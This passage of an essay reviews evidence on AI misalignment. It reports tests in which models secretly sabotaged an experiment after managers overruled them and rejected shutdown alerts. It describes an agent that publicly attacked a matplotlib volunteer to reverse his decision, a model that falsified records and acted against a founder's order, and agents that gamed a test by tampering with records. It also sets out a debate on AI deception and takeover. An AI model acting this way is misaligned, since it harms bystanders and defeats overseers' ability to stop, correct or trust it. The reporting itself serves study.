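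Newer tests have found other ways models act against the people in charge. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory, with 20 runs for each. In the scenario, managers have overruled the model's objection to an experiment that would remove another AI's ability to withdraw consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Most models interfered openly in some runs, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13.

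In this case the models bypassed their managers without hurting them. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they caution that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced text saying that it might be in a test.

An AI system may refuse to stop for reasons other than self-preservation. In the *SysAdmin* test, the researchers sometimes sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, usually because it thought an impostor had stolen the code used to authenticate them. The alerts arrived through the channel that ordinary users have, so its suspicion had some basis. But an operator trying to stop a dangerous system would face the same difficulty whether the system refused out of suspicion or to preserve itself.

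In at least one case outside a test, an AI agent put pressure on a person who had rejected its code. He was a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Lynch and colleagues report that the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The stakes were small, and one case can't establish how common such behaviour is.

### How much weight models give to people

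An AI could avoid harming people because it was trained to behave well, because it expected to be caught if it did harm, or because it cared about them. Only the last reason would still protect people if the AI no longer had to obey rules or fear punishment.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure AI models' preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred from the answers how much each model valued each outcome. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American. However, a forced choice between two written outcomes is weak evidence of what a model would do, and models' behaviour in longer tests can vary greatly between runs.

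In one scenario, for example, the founder of a failing company asks for help hiding from his investors that he paid himself $35,000. In one of Lynch and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 sent misleading notices, removed the payment from the records and refused only when he asked it to invent the board's approval. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Any concern the model had for the investors didn't reliably determine what it did.

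The Hugging Face agents sometimes had ethical doubts too, but METR found that these doubts rarely changed the agents' actions. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another carried on but avoided deleting or shutting down anything. In three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

Ethical concern did prevail in a smaller decision. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to private data, and it asked the others for their consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The group lost very little by not sending the email, while giving up the attack would have meant abandoning what it thought was its best chance of passing. Greenblatt would expect roughly this pattern from minds that care slightly about people. But this is only one decision,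 and the agents may have been following a rule against manipulating people without caring about the researcher.

### What good behaviour under supervision is worth

Critics of the pessimists think AI's friendly behaviour is stronger evidence of safety than the pessimists allow. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Their company, Mechanize, has an interest in this conclusion.

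Barnett and colleagues dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training gives AIs strange motives which would prove deadly once the AIs had power. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers six kinds of evidence, including the blackmail and murder scenarios. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that none of it is alien, since humans also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that no observation could refute the theory if bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour doesn't count against it. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office, which might be true but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

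Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because companies train AIs until they sound friendly, and many different goals could produce the same polite answers. They also argue that developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to win a conflict with humans, while the methods must work on the first AI that could. Barnett and colleagues doubt the dividing line will be so sharp. They expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as hard to control as a large company such as Microsoft, and think developers can find and correct problems during that time.

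The July incidents happened eight months after this essay appeared, and they support parts of both positions. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, getting a good score without doing the intended task, as one of the more plausible dangers. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents tried to do this at once. The agents' talk of peers and fairness also sounds more human than alien, but that isn't very reassuring, because the settlers who took Aboriginal land had human motives too.

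The incident also gives some support to the view that an AI's behaviour depends on whether it expects anyone to check. In at least a fifth of the transcripts, the agents showed clear interest in tampering with records they thought an automated examiner would read. They rarely discussed hiding anything from humans, though, and made little effort to conceal their reasoning. This looks more like an attempt to cheat on a test than a secret plan to act against humans later.

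For several days, more than a thousand capable agents had a private way to communicate, access to the internet and little human supervision. All the projects METR describes were ways to pass the test or to gain access that might help with it. This is some evidence against the idea that any capable AI will seek control as soon as people stop watching. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that these agents had no realistic chance of taking over the world, so any that wanted to had good reason to wait. That is true, but for the same reason the incident isn't evidence for their theory about what AIs would do if they could win.

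METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agents' willingness to harm outsiders for a test score is reason enough to worry about stronger agents with larger tasks. An agent told to build power stations as fast as possible could do great damage without pursuing any goal beyond its assignment. Whether it would keep building after meeting its target is a separate question. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last days or weeks, so that an agent has time to benefit from what it accumulates. Until researchers run such tests, the claim that capable AIs would gather resources without limit will rest mainly on theory.
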